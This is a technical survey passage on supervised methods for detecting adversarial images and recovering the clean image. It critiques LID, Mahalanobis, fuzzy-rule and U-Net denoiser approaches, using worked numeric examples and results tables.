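They turned instead to the convolutional layers, where each filter produces a small map showing how strongly it responds at each position in the image. They treated the values in each map as a sample and recorded its minimum, its maximum and its 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They also computed one PCA statistic for each direction:

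average over positions of |wᵀ(z − e)| / s

Here z is the list of all filter responses at one position, e is its average over clean images, w is the PCA direction, and s is the usual spread of clean images along that direction. A layer with 64 filters gives 64 of these statistics and 320 minima, maxima and percentiles, for a total of 384 numbers per image.

The detector is a cascade, a series of classifiers with one stage per layer. Each stage is a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two groups with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. If a stage classifies an image as clean with high confidence, the image leaves the cascade. Otherwise it goes on to the next stage, which adds the next layer's features. On VGG-16, Li and Li could clear more than 80% of clean images at the first layer without letting any attacked images through.

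The fractions of images that each stage passes on multiply along the cascade. If each stage wrongly clears 2% of the attacked images that reach it, nine stages catch 0.98⁹, or 83%, of them. If each stage passes on 60% of the clean images that reach it, 0.6⁹, or 1%, end up as false alarms. A long cascade can therefore have very few false alarms, but every extra stage can miss more attacks.

During training, each stage also removes the images it clears from the clean pool for the next stage, so later stages train on clean images that are harder to tell from attacks. Li and Li trained the cascade with 2,000 attacked images and 45,000 clean ones. PCA needs only clean images, and the detector uses no class labels, so only the SVM training requires attack labels.

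These tests used the L-BFGS attack, the optimisation method from Szegedy and colleagues' original work. Average accuracy was 83.4% on AlexNet, an older and shallower network, and 90.7% on VGG-16. The test set had 5,000 clean images and 2,000 attacked ones, so a detector that called every image clean would have scored 71%, which makes the AlexNet figure less impressive.

Li and Li then tried to repair the images they had detected by replacing each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so averaging blurs the picture but leaves it recognisable. It also partly cancels a perturbation that raises some pixel values and lowers neighbouring ones.

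| Treatment | Correct class among the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| Attacked image, untreated | Almost 0% |
| 3 × 3 average | 73.0% |
| 5 × 5 average | 68.0% |
| Foveation, an earlier method that crops to the object | 82.6% |
| Original clean image | 86.5% |

An image counts as repaired in the 73.0% figure if the correct class is among the model's top five predictions, so the model's first prediction was correct less often. The filter isn't trained, so it needs no labels or clean counterparts of the attacked images, which makes it a useful baseline for any repair network that needs them. Training the detector that decides which images to blur would still require attack labels.

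The target model's middle layers provide another way to correct its answer. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* takes a vote over the classes predicted from several of these layers, because the attack has corrupted the output of the last layers. The method keeps the layers that classify attacked images most accurately, so choosing them requires attacked images with known classes.

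### Measuring distance instead of learning features

Two well-known detectors compute their signals with a fixed formula and use attack labels mainly to decide how much each layer should count.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, look at how an image's nearest neighbours are spread around it. The volume of a ball of radius r grows as r in one dimension and as r² in two. In m dimensions it grows as rᵐ, so when m is large most of the points in the ball lie near its edge. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) works backwards from the distances to estimate m. If r₁ to r_k are the distances from an image's activations to those of its k nearest clean neighbours, then

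LID = −[ (1/k) Σ log(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹

For example, a clean image with neighbours at distances 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 has a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of 1.6. An attacked image with neighbours at 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 has an LID of 5.8, even though its farthest neighbour is at the same distance. Ma and colleagues argue that attacks push images slightly off the surface on which normal data lie, into a region with more dimensions.

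The detector was a logistic regression trained on the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of an image's activations at every layer, which gave 26 features for the CIFAR-10 network. LID was estimated at each layer from the distances to the image's nearest neighbours in a random batch of 100 clean images. The training data also included images with random noise as large as the attack's perturbation, labelled "not attacked", so that the detector wouldn't learn to flag noise in general.

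The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 as AUC, the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random unattacked one. Guessing would give 50%. The comparison method combines two earlier signals: how densely clean data surround the image, and how much the model's answer varies when parts of the network are switched off at random.

| Attack | Earlier signals combined | LID |
|---|---|---|
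| FGM, a close relative of FGSM | 70.4% | 82.4% |
| BIM, stopping once the image is misclassified | 81.3% | 82.5% |
| BIM, always running 50 steps | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| JSMA | 88.9% | 95.9% |
| CW | 93.8% | 98.9% |

The two BIM rows come from the same algorithm and differ only in when it stops. An image that has only just crossed the boundary is much harder to detect than one pushed well past it, so someone who trains and tests a detector on the 50-step version could easily overestimate how well it works.

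The LID formula has no weights to learn, but the detector still requires attack labels to train the logistic regression that weights the layers. Ma and colleagues also used these labels to choose k, picking the value with the best average detection score over all the attacks.

They tested an adaptive attack that aimed for both a low LID and a wrong answer, and it failed at least 95.7% of the time. But Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found LID ineffective against adversarial images made on a different network. An attacker without access to the target model would often have to make adversarial images this way.

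Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far an image's activations are from the centre of the nearest class. They average the activations of the clean training images in each class c to get a mean μ_c, and compute one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how the activations vary around those means. The score for an image with activations f(x) is

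M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The expression inside the maximum is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean images vary little. For example, if two uncorrelated activations have variances 4 and 0.25, an image 2 units from the mean along the first has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 4/4 = 1, and an image 2 units from the mean along the second has one of 4/0.25 = 16, although both are the same Euclidean distance from the mean.

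To score an image, Lee and colleagues first shift its pixels slightly in the direction that raises M, then compute M at each layer and take a weighted sum. In their tests, the shift helped to separate normal from abnormal images.

The builder uses class labels to choose which images to average for each mean. Attack labels are needed only for the layer weights, because, as *Pulling Back the Curtain* points out, the logistic regression that sets them trains on both clean and attacked images. A builder with no attacked images could weight every layer equally and still get a score, but uninformative layers would then count as much as useful ones. Lee and colleagues report that their method is more robust than others to wrong class labels and small training sets.

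On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet classifier, it caught 95.8% of CW images at a false alarm rate of 5%, compared with 82.9% for LID.

### Why a new target model means a new detector

All these detectors depend on the weights of the classifier they were trained on. Suppose an attached detector has learned that a strong response from filter 37 suggests an attack. If the owner retrains the classifier from a different random start, filter 37 may respond to something else, even with the same architecture and training images. Distances carry over slightly better because they don't depend on the order of the filters, but their typical size changes from one network to another. A detector with one weight for each of 26 layers also has no obvious way to work on a network with 50 layers.

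The attacked images also go out of date, as the shop's did when the vendor updated its model, because attacks on the new model may use different perturbations.

| Signal | To redo with clean images | To redo with newly attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Attached network | Record the activations again | Train the whole detector and recheck where to attach it |
| Extra class | Train the classifier | Train the extra class in the same run |
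| Filter statistics | PCA directions, averages and spreads | The SVM at every stage |
| LID | Activations of the clean neighbours | Layer weights and the choice of k |
| Mahalanobis distance | Class means and covariance | Layer weights |

The computing time required depends on how often the models change. A company that runs five classifiers and updates each one monthly needs 60 new detectors a year. If each detector needs 50,000 CW images, which take about 14 hours of graphics-processor time to make, making the images alone takes about 840 hours, or 35 days, a year. A Mahalanobis detector might need far fewer attacked images, since it has only one weight per layer to learn from them.

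An update that changes only the classifier's last layer is a partial exception. Activations in the earlier layers stay the same, so a detector attached there still receives the signals it was trained on. The detector still needs testing on new attacks, because the decision boundary those attacks must cross has moved.

### Recent supervised detectors

Sharawy and colleagues still used the basic recipe in 2026. They froze a ResNet already trained to classify photographs, replaced its last layer and trained only that layer with cross-entropy. Their evidence that the resulting detector catches attacks is weak. They built the two-way detector by copying two rows of weights from a layer with about 100 outputs, without explaining why those rows should represent "clean" and "attacked". Validation accuracy for the ResNet-50 version drops to 0.3 in one training round and is mostly 0.7 in the others.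 They report no detection rate or false alarm rate for any attack.

*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results and uses no internal signals. It calculates 51 features from the image itself. Nine describe how the image's detail is divided between coarse and fine patterns, and 39 describe how sharply and in which directions brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. Two more cover edges and texture, and the last measures how far the image is from a reference set of normal images. A small classifier with 1,000 to 30,000 parameters then learns from these features and attack labels.

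The detector's accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.75% on attacks it had trained on, and between 86.17% and 99.6% on attacks it hadn't. The tests covered FGSM, PGD, CW and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier detectors' scores because the images and attack settings were different. Accuracy also doesn't separate false alarms from missed attacks. If half the test images were clean, a detector with 97.8% accuracy could have wrongly flagged up to 4.4% of the clean ones.

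The 51 features don't depend on the target model, so one detector could in principle protect several classifiers. But the attacked training images came from attacks on particular networks, so the builder has to check that the detector recognises attacks on a new classifier. Features that measure fine detail are also especially likely to pick up any difference in compression between the clean and attacked files.

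## Training a detector with fuzzy rules

Li, Angelov and Suri, of Lancaster University, built a supervised fuzzy-logic detector that gets its features from a separate network instead of the target model. They later named it among the methods limited by their need for labelled data. They first described the detector in a 2023 conference paper, *Fuzzy Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks*, and published a longer version, *Adversarial Attack Detection via Fuzzy Predictions*, in a peer-reviewed journal in 2024.

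In both papers the features come from EfficientNetV2-XL, a large image classifier already trained on ILSVRC. Retraining the target model therefore doesn't change the detector's features. But a perturbation made to fool the target model may barely affect those features, which would leave the detector with little evidence of an attack.

### Degrees of membership

In ordinary set theory an object is either in a set or outside it, and writers on fuzzy logic call such a set crisp. A fuzzy set gives each object a degree of membership between 0 and 1. For example, someone 1.80 metres tall might belong to the set of tall people to degree 0.6. A membership function converts the measurement into the degree. The triangular kind, which the Lancaster detector uses, rises in a straight line to a peak and falls again:

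μ(x) = max(0, 1 − |x − c| / w)

Here c is the value at the peak and w is the distance from the peak at which the degree reaches 0.

A degree of membership of 0.6 describes how well the word "tall" fits the person, whose height we know exactly, so it is not a probability. By contrast, if a well-calibrated detector outputs 0.6, about six in ten images with that score are attacked. "Attacked" would also make a poor fuzzy set, because a program either altered the image or didn't. Li and colleagues instead use fuzzy sets for the size of the difference between two images, which suits them better. The 2023 version has three levels of difference ("high", "ok" and "low"), and the 2024 version has five, from "very clean" to "extreme noisy".

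Li and colleagues call the later version a type-2 fuzzy system. In such a system, each degree of membership is a fuzzy set instead of a single number, because the degree is itself uncertain. Their formulas, however, use single numbers.

### One image, step by step

The following example uses invented numbers and only four feature values. The builder attacks a clean picture and passes both versions through EfficientNetV2-XL, which gives

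clean features F_c = (0.20, 0.50, 0.30, 0.80)

attacked features F_a = (0.30, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60)

The 2024 detector takes the mean squared difference between them:

L_F = (1/N) Σ (F_a − F_c)² = (0.01 + 0.09 + 0 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.035

Li and colleagues chose this measure because it is simple, easy to interpret and differentiable. The 2023 algorithm instead uses cross-entropy, which normally compares probabilities, even though raw feature values aren't probabilities.

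The detector then converts the difference into degrees of membership. If the largest difference in the training data is 0.05, a difference of 0.035 becomes 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the five levels peak at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, each with w = 0.25, this difference is "very noisy" to degree 0.8 and "medium" to degree 0.2.

The published rules don't use these levels directly. Their conditions concern the feature values:

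IF o₁ is around o₁* AND o₂ is around o₂* AND … THEN Pᵢ

Here o₁, o₂ and so on are the image's features, the starred values are the rule's prototype (a stored example of what it should match), and Pᵢ is the rule's prediction. In the worked example, Pᵢ is a score from 0 (clean) to 1 (attacked). "Around" means closer than a distance α, which training can adjust. The worked example follows the 2023 algorithm in predicting from the attacked features, and it keeps α at 0.15 throughout.

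| Rule | Prototype | Largest gap from F_a | Applies? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.30, 0.55) | 0.05 | Yes | 0.9 |
| 2 | (0.35, 0.10, 0.40, 0.65) | 0.10 | Yes | 0.3 |
| 3 | (0.20, 0.30, 0.25, 0.70) | 0.10 | Yes | 0.2 |
| 4 | (0.20, 0.50, 0.30, 0.80) | 0.30 | No | 0.1 |

The last step, defuzzification, turns the rules' predictions into one answer. Both papers use the centroid, a weighted average:

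P = Σ μ(Pᵢ) Pᵢ / Σ μ(Pᵢ)

Suppose the weights reflect how closely each rule matches. A triangular function with w = 0.15, applied to each rule's largest gap, gives rule 1 a weight of 0.67 and rules 2 and 3 a weight of 0.33 each. P is then 0.575, so a detector with a cut-off of 0.5 flags the image.

The 2024 formula does not work like this. It sets μ to 1 if a rule's prediction lies between two trainable limits, a and b, and to 0 otherwise. If k rules apply and their predictions lie within the limits, every weight is 1 and the centroid becomes

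P = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_k) / k

This is a plain average. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.95, the example gives (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.467, and the detector misses the attack. Rule 1 matches the image much more closely than the other two rules, but all three count equally. The plain average could give the better answer with different numbers, but it always ignores how well each rule fits, which is the information fuzzy membership is supposed to keep.

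The hard limits also make the result change abruptly. If the features shift just enough to put rule 3 out of range, P rises from 0.467 to 0.6 and the verdict changes. With triangular weights, a rule near the edge of its range already has almost no weight, so losing it makes little difference. Li and colleagues say that fuzzy sets are more robust to noise because crisp sets depend on exact values, but the hard limits make their formula depend on exact values too.

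They also describe another method, in which the detector adds up the membership degrees for each rule and calls the image an anomaly if the sum exceeds a threshold. In the example, rule 1's four conditions hold to degrees 0.67, 0.67, 1 and 0.67, which add up to 3, far above the threshold of 0.5 that they use elsewhere. A clean image that closely matched a rule for clean images would also exceed the threshold, so the method makes sense only if every rule describes attacked images. They don't explain how this method relates to the centroid.

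### Choosing the rules

The 2024 version adds a fitness score for judging rules, which is the sum of a confidence and a support. Leaving out some inner sums, Li and colleagues define them as

confidence = matches among images of the rule's class / matches among all images

support = matches among images of the rule's class / number of images

An image matches a rule when its membership degree is above a threshold T. The table gives the scores of four invented rules that predict "attacked", on 500 attacked and 500 clean images.

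| Rule | Attacked images matched | Clean images matched | Confidence | Support | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful but imperfect | 160 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| Very narrow | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Matches everything | 500 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Perfect | 500 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

The perfect rule scores highest, but a rule that matches every image scores higher than one that is right four times out of five. The problem gets worse when attacked images outnumber clean ones. If 87.5% of the training images are attacked, a rule that matches every image scores 1.75 out of a possible 1.875. A builder could instead subtract the share of clean images matched from the share of attacked images matched, which would give these four rules scores of 0.24, 0.02, 0 and 1.

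The published algorithm has another problem. It goes through the rules in order and, if a rule has a lower fitness than the one before it, replaces that rule with a copy of the previous one. If four rules score 0.9, 1.2, 1.0 and 1.1, the last two become copies of the second. With 35 rules, every rule after the fittest would become a copy of it. But Li and colleagues report that accuracy depends noticeably on the number of rules, which would be surprising if most of them were duplicates, so their program probably does something the printed algorithm leaves out.

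One possibility is a search for new rules. The support formula also counts over "mutant vectors", described as combinations of the difference levels. The term comes from evolutionary search, where a program creates new candidates by combining existing ones, but the printed algorithm has no such step.

### What the loss can teach

After each prediction, training computes a loss that depends on whether the answer was right:

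L = λ₁ · L_F if the prediction is wrong

L = L_F / λ₂ if the prediction is right

With λ₁ = λ₂ = 2, the example's L_F of 0.035 gives a loss of 0.07 for a wrong answer and 0.0175 for a right one, so a mistake counts four times as much. Li and colleagues set both values between 1 and 10, so this ratio can range from 1 to 100. They tuned the values for each dataset and attack, and found that smaller values raised accuracy slightly, from 89.3% to 89.8%. Someone running the detector in service doesn't know which attack is coming, so they would have to choose compromise values to use for every attack.

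The algorithm counts a prediction as right if P equals the label. An average such as 0.467 equals neither 0 nor 1, so the builder has to round it first.

It is less clear how this loss can improve the rules. The 2024 algorithm uses it to adjust the distances α and the limits a and b, but L_F, as the formula defines it, depends only on the two sets of features. Changing α from 0.15 to 0.16 leaves L_F at 0.035, and the multiplier changes only if the verdict flips. The gradient with respect to α is therefore zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot use it to adjust α.

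Training the encoder as well would make things worse. The easiest way to reduce L_F would be to make the features of clean and attacked images more alike, which would remove the differences that the detector needs.

The text of both papers, however, describes L_F as the loss between the label and the fuzzy prediction. Li and colleagues give a similar account in their recovery paper. With squared error, for example, an attacked image with P = 0.467 would have a loss of (1 − 0.467)² = 0.284. Raising rule 1's prediction from 0.9 to 0.94, which is still within the limits, would raise P to 0.48 and cut the loss to 0.27, so training can improve the rules. The 2023 algorithm adjusts the function that produces the predictions, and is the more workable version. Even in that version, a small change to α has no effect unless it brings a rule into range or takes one out.

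The training settings are ordinary. Li and colleagues trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 32, with a learning rate of 0.0008. The 2023 version trained for 200 epochs.

### Which parts raise the score

An ablation removes parts of a system to see how much each contributes. Li and colleagues ran one using different attacks and datasets for training and testing.

| Version | Accuracy |
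|---|---|
| No fuzzy rules | 61.6% |
| Fuzzy rules | 69.3% |
| Fuzzy rules and confidence | 70.8% |
| Fuzzy rules and support | 71.1% |
| Fuzzy rules and the full fitness score | 73.4% |

The rules add 7.7 percentage points and the fitness score another 4.1. Each figure is an average over 18,000 decisions. Li and colleagues describe these as 1,000 images from each of three datasets under six attacks, but they also say that the ablation used ImageNet-R. If there were 3,000 different pictures, sampling error would be less than two points either way. The gain from the rules is much larger than that, but the 0.3-point gap between confidence and support could easily be sampling error. They don't report the spread across repeated training runs, so some of the differences could come from random initialization.

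The most important comparison is with the version without rules, which the paper barely describes. It says only that the decoder, the part of the network after the encoder, was trained on crisp values, and doesn't give the output function or loss. If that version had a badly trained yes-or-no output, almost any sensible replacement might have gained several points.

The choice of encoder matters much less, at least when the attacks are familiar. Replacing EfficientNetV2-XL with the much older VGG-16 lowered average accuracy from 88.6% to 88.4%. Using EfficientNetV2-XL in a competing detector raised that detector's accuracy by only 0.3 points.

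Li and colleagues chose 35 rules and a threshold of T = 0.5 by trying different values on ImageNet-R, using 10,000 images under all seven attacks. They suggest that too few rules leave some kinds of input uncovered. As T increased from 0.01, accuracy rose to a peak near T = 0.5 and then fell. They don't say whether they chose these settings on the validation images or the test images. Using the test images would slightly inflate the final scores.

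A person sets the threshold using the distribution of the data and their own judgement, although the paper calls it "adaptive". The paper recommends tuning it again for each new dataset. The builder can do this only by comparing accuracy at different thresholds, which requires clean and attacked images from that dataset with correct attack labels.

### Is a crisp output really the problem?

Both papers justify fuzzy logic on the grounds that crisp detectors are hard to train because the loss is not differentiable. This is true of a network trained directly on its final yes-or-no output. Suppose the network computes a score z for an attacked image and outputs "attacked" only if z is above 0. Scores of −0.3 and −0.2 both give the wrong output and a loss of 1, so the loss provides no signal that the second score is better.

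Ordinary detectors don't learn this way, because they apply the cross-entropy loss to a probability. At z = −0.3 the probability is 0.43 and the loss is 0.85, and at z = −0.2 they are 0.45 and 0.80. The loss falls smoothly as z rises. Metzen and colleagues trained their attached detector with this loss in 2017, six years before the first fuzzy paper.

Li and colleagues similarly explain the gain in their ablation by saying that fuzzy predictions change gradually at the boundary, where crisp ones jump. But a probability also changes gradually. To find out what the rules contribute, they would need to train a detector with an ordinary probability output on the same features and images, and neither paper reports this comparison.

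Rules could still offer more than a soft output, because each one covers a limited region around its prototype. For example, a feature might be low for clean pictures of empty sky, high for clean pictures of dense leaves, and in between for most attacked pictures. Logistic regression on that feature alone can draw only one boundary, so it misclassifies one of the clean groups. Three rules centred on low, middle and high values can separate all three groups. But a small neural network can do this too, so a fair comparison should include one.

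Because each rule covers a limited region, a rule-based detector can also identify images unlike anything in its training data. If no rule applies to an image, the centroid is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Logistic regression, by contrast, often becomes more confident as an image moves away from the boundary, even where there were no training examples. Neither paper specifies what the detector should do when no rule applies, but a photo-upload service could send those images to a person for review.

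Fuzzy rules are often attractive because people can read them, but that advantage mostly disappears here because the rules have too many conditions. At the end of EfficientNetV2-XL, a 224 × 224 pixel image produces a 7 × 7 grid with 1,280 values at each position, or 62,720 features. If the detector uses that layer, 35 rules contain about 2.2 million conditions, none of which refers to anything a person could name. Neither paper prints a learned rule.

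### The missing clean picture

In training, the detector compares an attacked picture with its clean original, but in use it receives only one picture and has to decide whether that picture is attacked. If the system had the clean original, it could pass that to the classifier and would not need a detector.

Neither paper states what replaces the clean features at this point. The 2024 paper's only description of how the detector classifies an image in use is the summing procedure, and it doesn't mention a clean image. Li and colleagues link to source code in the 2023 paper, and anyone building the detector would need to look for the missing step there or ask them.

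The published scores suggest that the tests didn't use the real clean originals. If they had, the mean squared difference would be exactly zero for a clean picture and above zero for almost any attacked one, so a detector could be nearly perfect by checking for zero. But the Lancaster detector mostly scores in the 80s, even on attacks it was trained on.

Some evidence suggests that a reconstruction fills the gap. Li and colleagues place their method among detectors based on pre-processing and reconstruction. Both papers show pictures described as reconstructions from attacked images, but neither describes the network that made them. In the recovery paper, Li and colleagues say that supervised methods in general reconstruct the clean image and compare it with the input.

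If that is how the detector works, the builder has to use reconstructions in training as well. Suppose training with real originals gives differences of 0 for clean pictures and 0.035 for attacked ones, and the detector learns a boundary halfway between, at 0.0175. A reconstruction always loses some detail, so in use a clean picture might differ from its reconstruction by 0.02, and the detector would flag it as attacked. If the builder trained the detector on reconstructions, the boundary it learned would account for that loss.

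The 2023 algorithm supports a different reading. Its rules take only the attacked features as input, so in use they could be applied to any incoming picture without its clean version. The difference between clean and attacked features would then matter only in training. This design is easier to build, but it gives up measuring how far a picture has moved from its clean version, which is where the fuzzy levels are supposed to come from.

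A builder who has to supply the missing step could choose among several replacements, each with its own cost.

| Replacement for the clean features | What the builder needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Features of a reconstructed picture | A trained recoverer | Reconstruction errors look like attacks |
| Features of a blurred copy | Nothing beyond the incoming picture | Blurring also changes sharp clean pictures |
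| Typical features of clean pictures | A varied clean collection | Two clean pictures can differ more than a clean one and its attacked version |
| None; the rules use the incoming features alone | Prototypes learned in training | Unfamiliar subjects may match no rule |

Li and colleagues may be moving towards using typical features. They plan to use the densest points in the data as prototypes when they calculate the difference between clean and attacked images.

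Training with the published formula also requires the clean version of every attacked image, whereas most supervised detectors can be trained with attack labels alone. A photo-upload service that finds attacked pictures among its users' files could therefore use them to train an ordinary detector, but not one that relies on this formula.

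## Training a network to recover the clean image

To train a supervised recoverer, developers usually pass attacked images through a network, compare each output with the clean version of the same image, and adjust the weights to reduce the difference. After training, the recoverer no longer requires the clean versions.

### Predicting the picture or the noise

The network can output the clean picture directly, or it can output a correction, n, that the system adds to the attacked picture. This correction is negative noise, and a perfect one equals −δ. Since x' = x + δ, the error that remains after adding it is

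(x' + n) − x = n + δ

A network that outputs a picture g has the error g − x, while one that outputs a correction n has the error x' + n − x. If g and x' + n are the same picture, the errors, and therefore the squared errors, are equal at every pixel. The gradients with respect to the outputs are also equal, because a small change to one output value changes the loss by the same amount in both designs. The loss therefore gives no reason to prefer either design, and they differ only in what the layers have to compute.

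Take a picture of four grey pixels:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean picture, x | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Perturbation, δ | −0.03 | +0.03 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Attacked picture, x' | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Predicted correction, n | +0.02 | −0.02 | +0.03 | −0.04 |
| Recovered picture, x' + n | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Remaining error, n + δ | −0.01 | +0.01 | 0 | −0.01 |

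The correction cuts the mean squared error from 0.0009 to 0.000075. A network that output 0.49, 0.41, 0.30 and 0.59 directly would have the same error.

Suppose both networks start training with outputs near zero. The noise-predicting system returns the attacked picture, with an error of 0.0009. The network that predicts the clean picture directly returns a black picture, with an error of 0.215, about 240 times as large. It first has to learn to copy the picture accurately. If it removed the whole perturbation but made every pixel 10% too dark, its error would be 0.00215, more than twice the error of leaving the attacked picture unchanged.

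When the system adds a correction to the attacked picture, any part of the perturbation that the network fails to predict stays in the result. If the network instead generates the whole picture, the perturbation survives only if the layers pass it on, but the picture's fine detail has to get through the same layers.

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) built one network of each kind for ImageNet photographs. Their whole-picture network reduces the image to a compact description and redraws it from that. Their noise-predicting network is a U-Net, which also shrinks the image and enlarges it again but has links that carry fine detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. The table gives the target model's accuracy and the average absolute pixel error, in the paper's units, for perturbations of up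 to 4 and up to 16 levels on the 0–255 scale.

| | No recoverer | Whole picture | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean images | 76.7% | 58.3% | 75.3% |
| Accuracy, 4 levels | 14.5% | 51.4% | 20.0% |
| Accuracy, 16 levels | 14.4% | 36.7% | 13.8% |
| Pixel error, 4 levels | 0.0177 | 0.0359 | 0.0140 |
| Pixel error, 16 levels | 0.0437 | 0.0360 | 0.0164 |

The whole-picture network damaged clean images badly, and the noise-predicting one left most of the attack's effect in place. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what each network outputs, because only the noise-predicting network had the extra links. In the 4-level rows, the whole-picture network more than tripled the accuracy even though it doubled the pixel error.

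### Bana, Loya and Kulkarni's recoverer

*Robust Recovery of Adversarial Examples* (Bana, Loya and Kulkarni, 2021) presents the third method that Li, Angelov and Suri single out as limited by its need for labels. Negative noise is central to the method. The paper was presented at *A Blessing in Disguise*, a 2021 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that took papers of up to four pages, plus references and appendices, and had no official proceedings.

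According to the abstract, the recoverer is a U-Net with self-attention and cross-attention. Self-attention computes the features at each position as a weighted mix of features from all positions, with larger weights for positions that match well. Cross-attention mixes features from a second set, such as those from another part of the network. Both let distant parts of a picture affect the repair of one pixel. An ordinary convolution can't do this in a single layer because it covers only a small neighbourhood.

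The main claim is that the network can effectively recover images attacked at more than four times the strength that the best earlier model could handle. This would be a large improvement, since four times the strength means sixteen times the squared error when every pixel changes by the maximum allowed amount. But the abstract doesn't identify the earlier model, the attack or the dataset, and it gives no accuracy threshold for effective recovery. It also describes the network as smaller than VGG-13, which is a loose limit because the standard ImageNet version of VGG-13 has about 133 million parameters.

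Bana and colleagues also compared noise reconstruction with image reconstruction. This comparison would be the most useful to someone building a recovery system, but the abstract mentions differences between the two without identifying the better one.

Li and colleagues seem to describe generating negative noise and reconstructing the entire image as two steps in one procedure, though they could mean only that adding the noise restores the whole image. A more important discrepancy is that their results table lists VGG-13 as the method's network, while the abstract by Bana and colleagues mentions VGG-13 only to compare sizes. Li and colleagues reproduced the competing methods themselves, so they may have tested a different architecture from the one Bana and colleagues designed. The reproduced version averaged 70.3% by a pixel-based measure on attacks seen in training, the best of the supervised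 methods.

Li and colleagues class the method as supervised, but the abstract doesn't describe the training data. A network that learns by comparing its output with the true perturbation needs pairs of clean and adversarial images, because computing δ = x' − x requires both.

### Matching what the classifier computes

A repair can remove nearly all of the pixel error and still fail. Suppose the target model gives the four-pixel picture the score

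f(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 2x₃ − x₄ + 0.15

and outputs "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" otherwise. Repair A below is the recovered picture from the earlier table.

| Picture | Pixels | Total squared error | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.50, 0.40, 0.30, 0.60 | 0 | 0.05 | Cat |
| Attacked | 0.47, 0.43, 0.27, 0.63 | 0.0036 | −0.25 | Dog |
| Repair A | 0.49, 0.41, 0.30, 0.59 | 0.0003 | −0.01 | Dog |
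| Repair B | 0.51, 0.41, 0.30, 0.59 | 0.0003 | 0.05 | Cat |
| Repair C | 0.54, 0.43, 0.34, 0.68 | 0.0105 | 0.05 | Cat |

Repair A removes over 90% of the squared error but fails because the remaining error still points in a harmful direction. Repair B has the same squared error as A but works, and Repair C works even though it is further from the original than the attacked image is.

In a deep network, small leftovers can also grow from layer to layer. Liao and colleagues measured this growth at each layer l as

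E_l = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

where x̂ is the recovered picture and f_l gives the activations at that layer. They averaged it over 30 attacked images. The denoiser trained on pixels greatly reduced the difference at the input, but by the top layer the difference was close to that of the unrepaired images and much higher than random noise produced.

They therefore changed the loss to

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖

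with ‖·‖ as the sum of absolute differences. Training passes the recovered and clean pictures through the frozen target model, and the gradient travels back through that model to the recoverer. In the four-pixel example, with the score in place of f_l, repair A has a loss of 0.06 and repairs B and C have none.

One version trains the recovery network so that the recovered image produces the same activations as the clean image in the classifier's last convolutional layer. Another matches the logits, which are the class scores before the classifier converts them to probabilities. A third doesn't compare the two images and instead trains the recovery network on the classification loss for the true class.

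| Training target | Clean images | 4 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recoverer | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% |
| Clean pixels | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% |
| Clean features | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% |
| Clean logits | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% |
| Class labels | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% |

All four recoverers use the same U-Net, so the gain comes from the loss. The training data combined 30,000 clean photographs with seven pairings of attack and attacked network, giving 210,000 image pairs with attack strengths from 1 to 16 levels. Training the recoverer took fewer than 30 passes through this data, or at most about 6 million image passes. The adversarially trained classifier that Liao and colleagues compared it with needed about 240 million image passes and scored 58.0% at 16 levels.

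The recoverer that matches logits doesn't really restore the original, because its output, like repair C, has more pixel noise than the attacked image. Liao and colleagues fitted a line relating the perturbation each network removed to the true perturbation. A perfect recoverer would have a slope of 1, but the slopes were below 1 for pixel training and above 1 for logit training. A slope below 1 is plausible whenever the network can't tell how strong an attack was. If the perturbation at a pixel is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05, removing 0.03 minimises the expected absolute error. This leaves 0.02 of the strongest perturbation in place and removes 0.02 too much from the weakest.

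A recoverer trained on one classifier's logits can also work with another classifier, even though this training adds changes that suit the first. When Liao and colleagues put a recoverer trained with Inception v3 in front of a ResNet, accuracy at 16 levels rose from 38.4% to 71.7%. A recoverer trained with the ResNet reached 72.9%. An owner who updates a classifier may therefore be able to keep the old recoverer for a while, which is harder with a detector attached to the classifier's layers.

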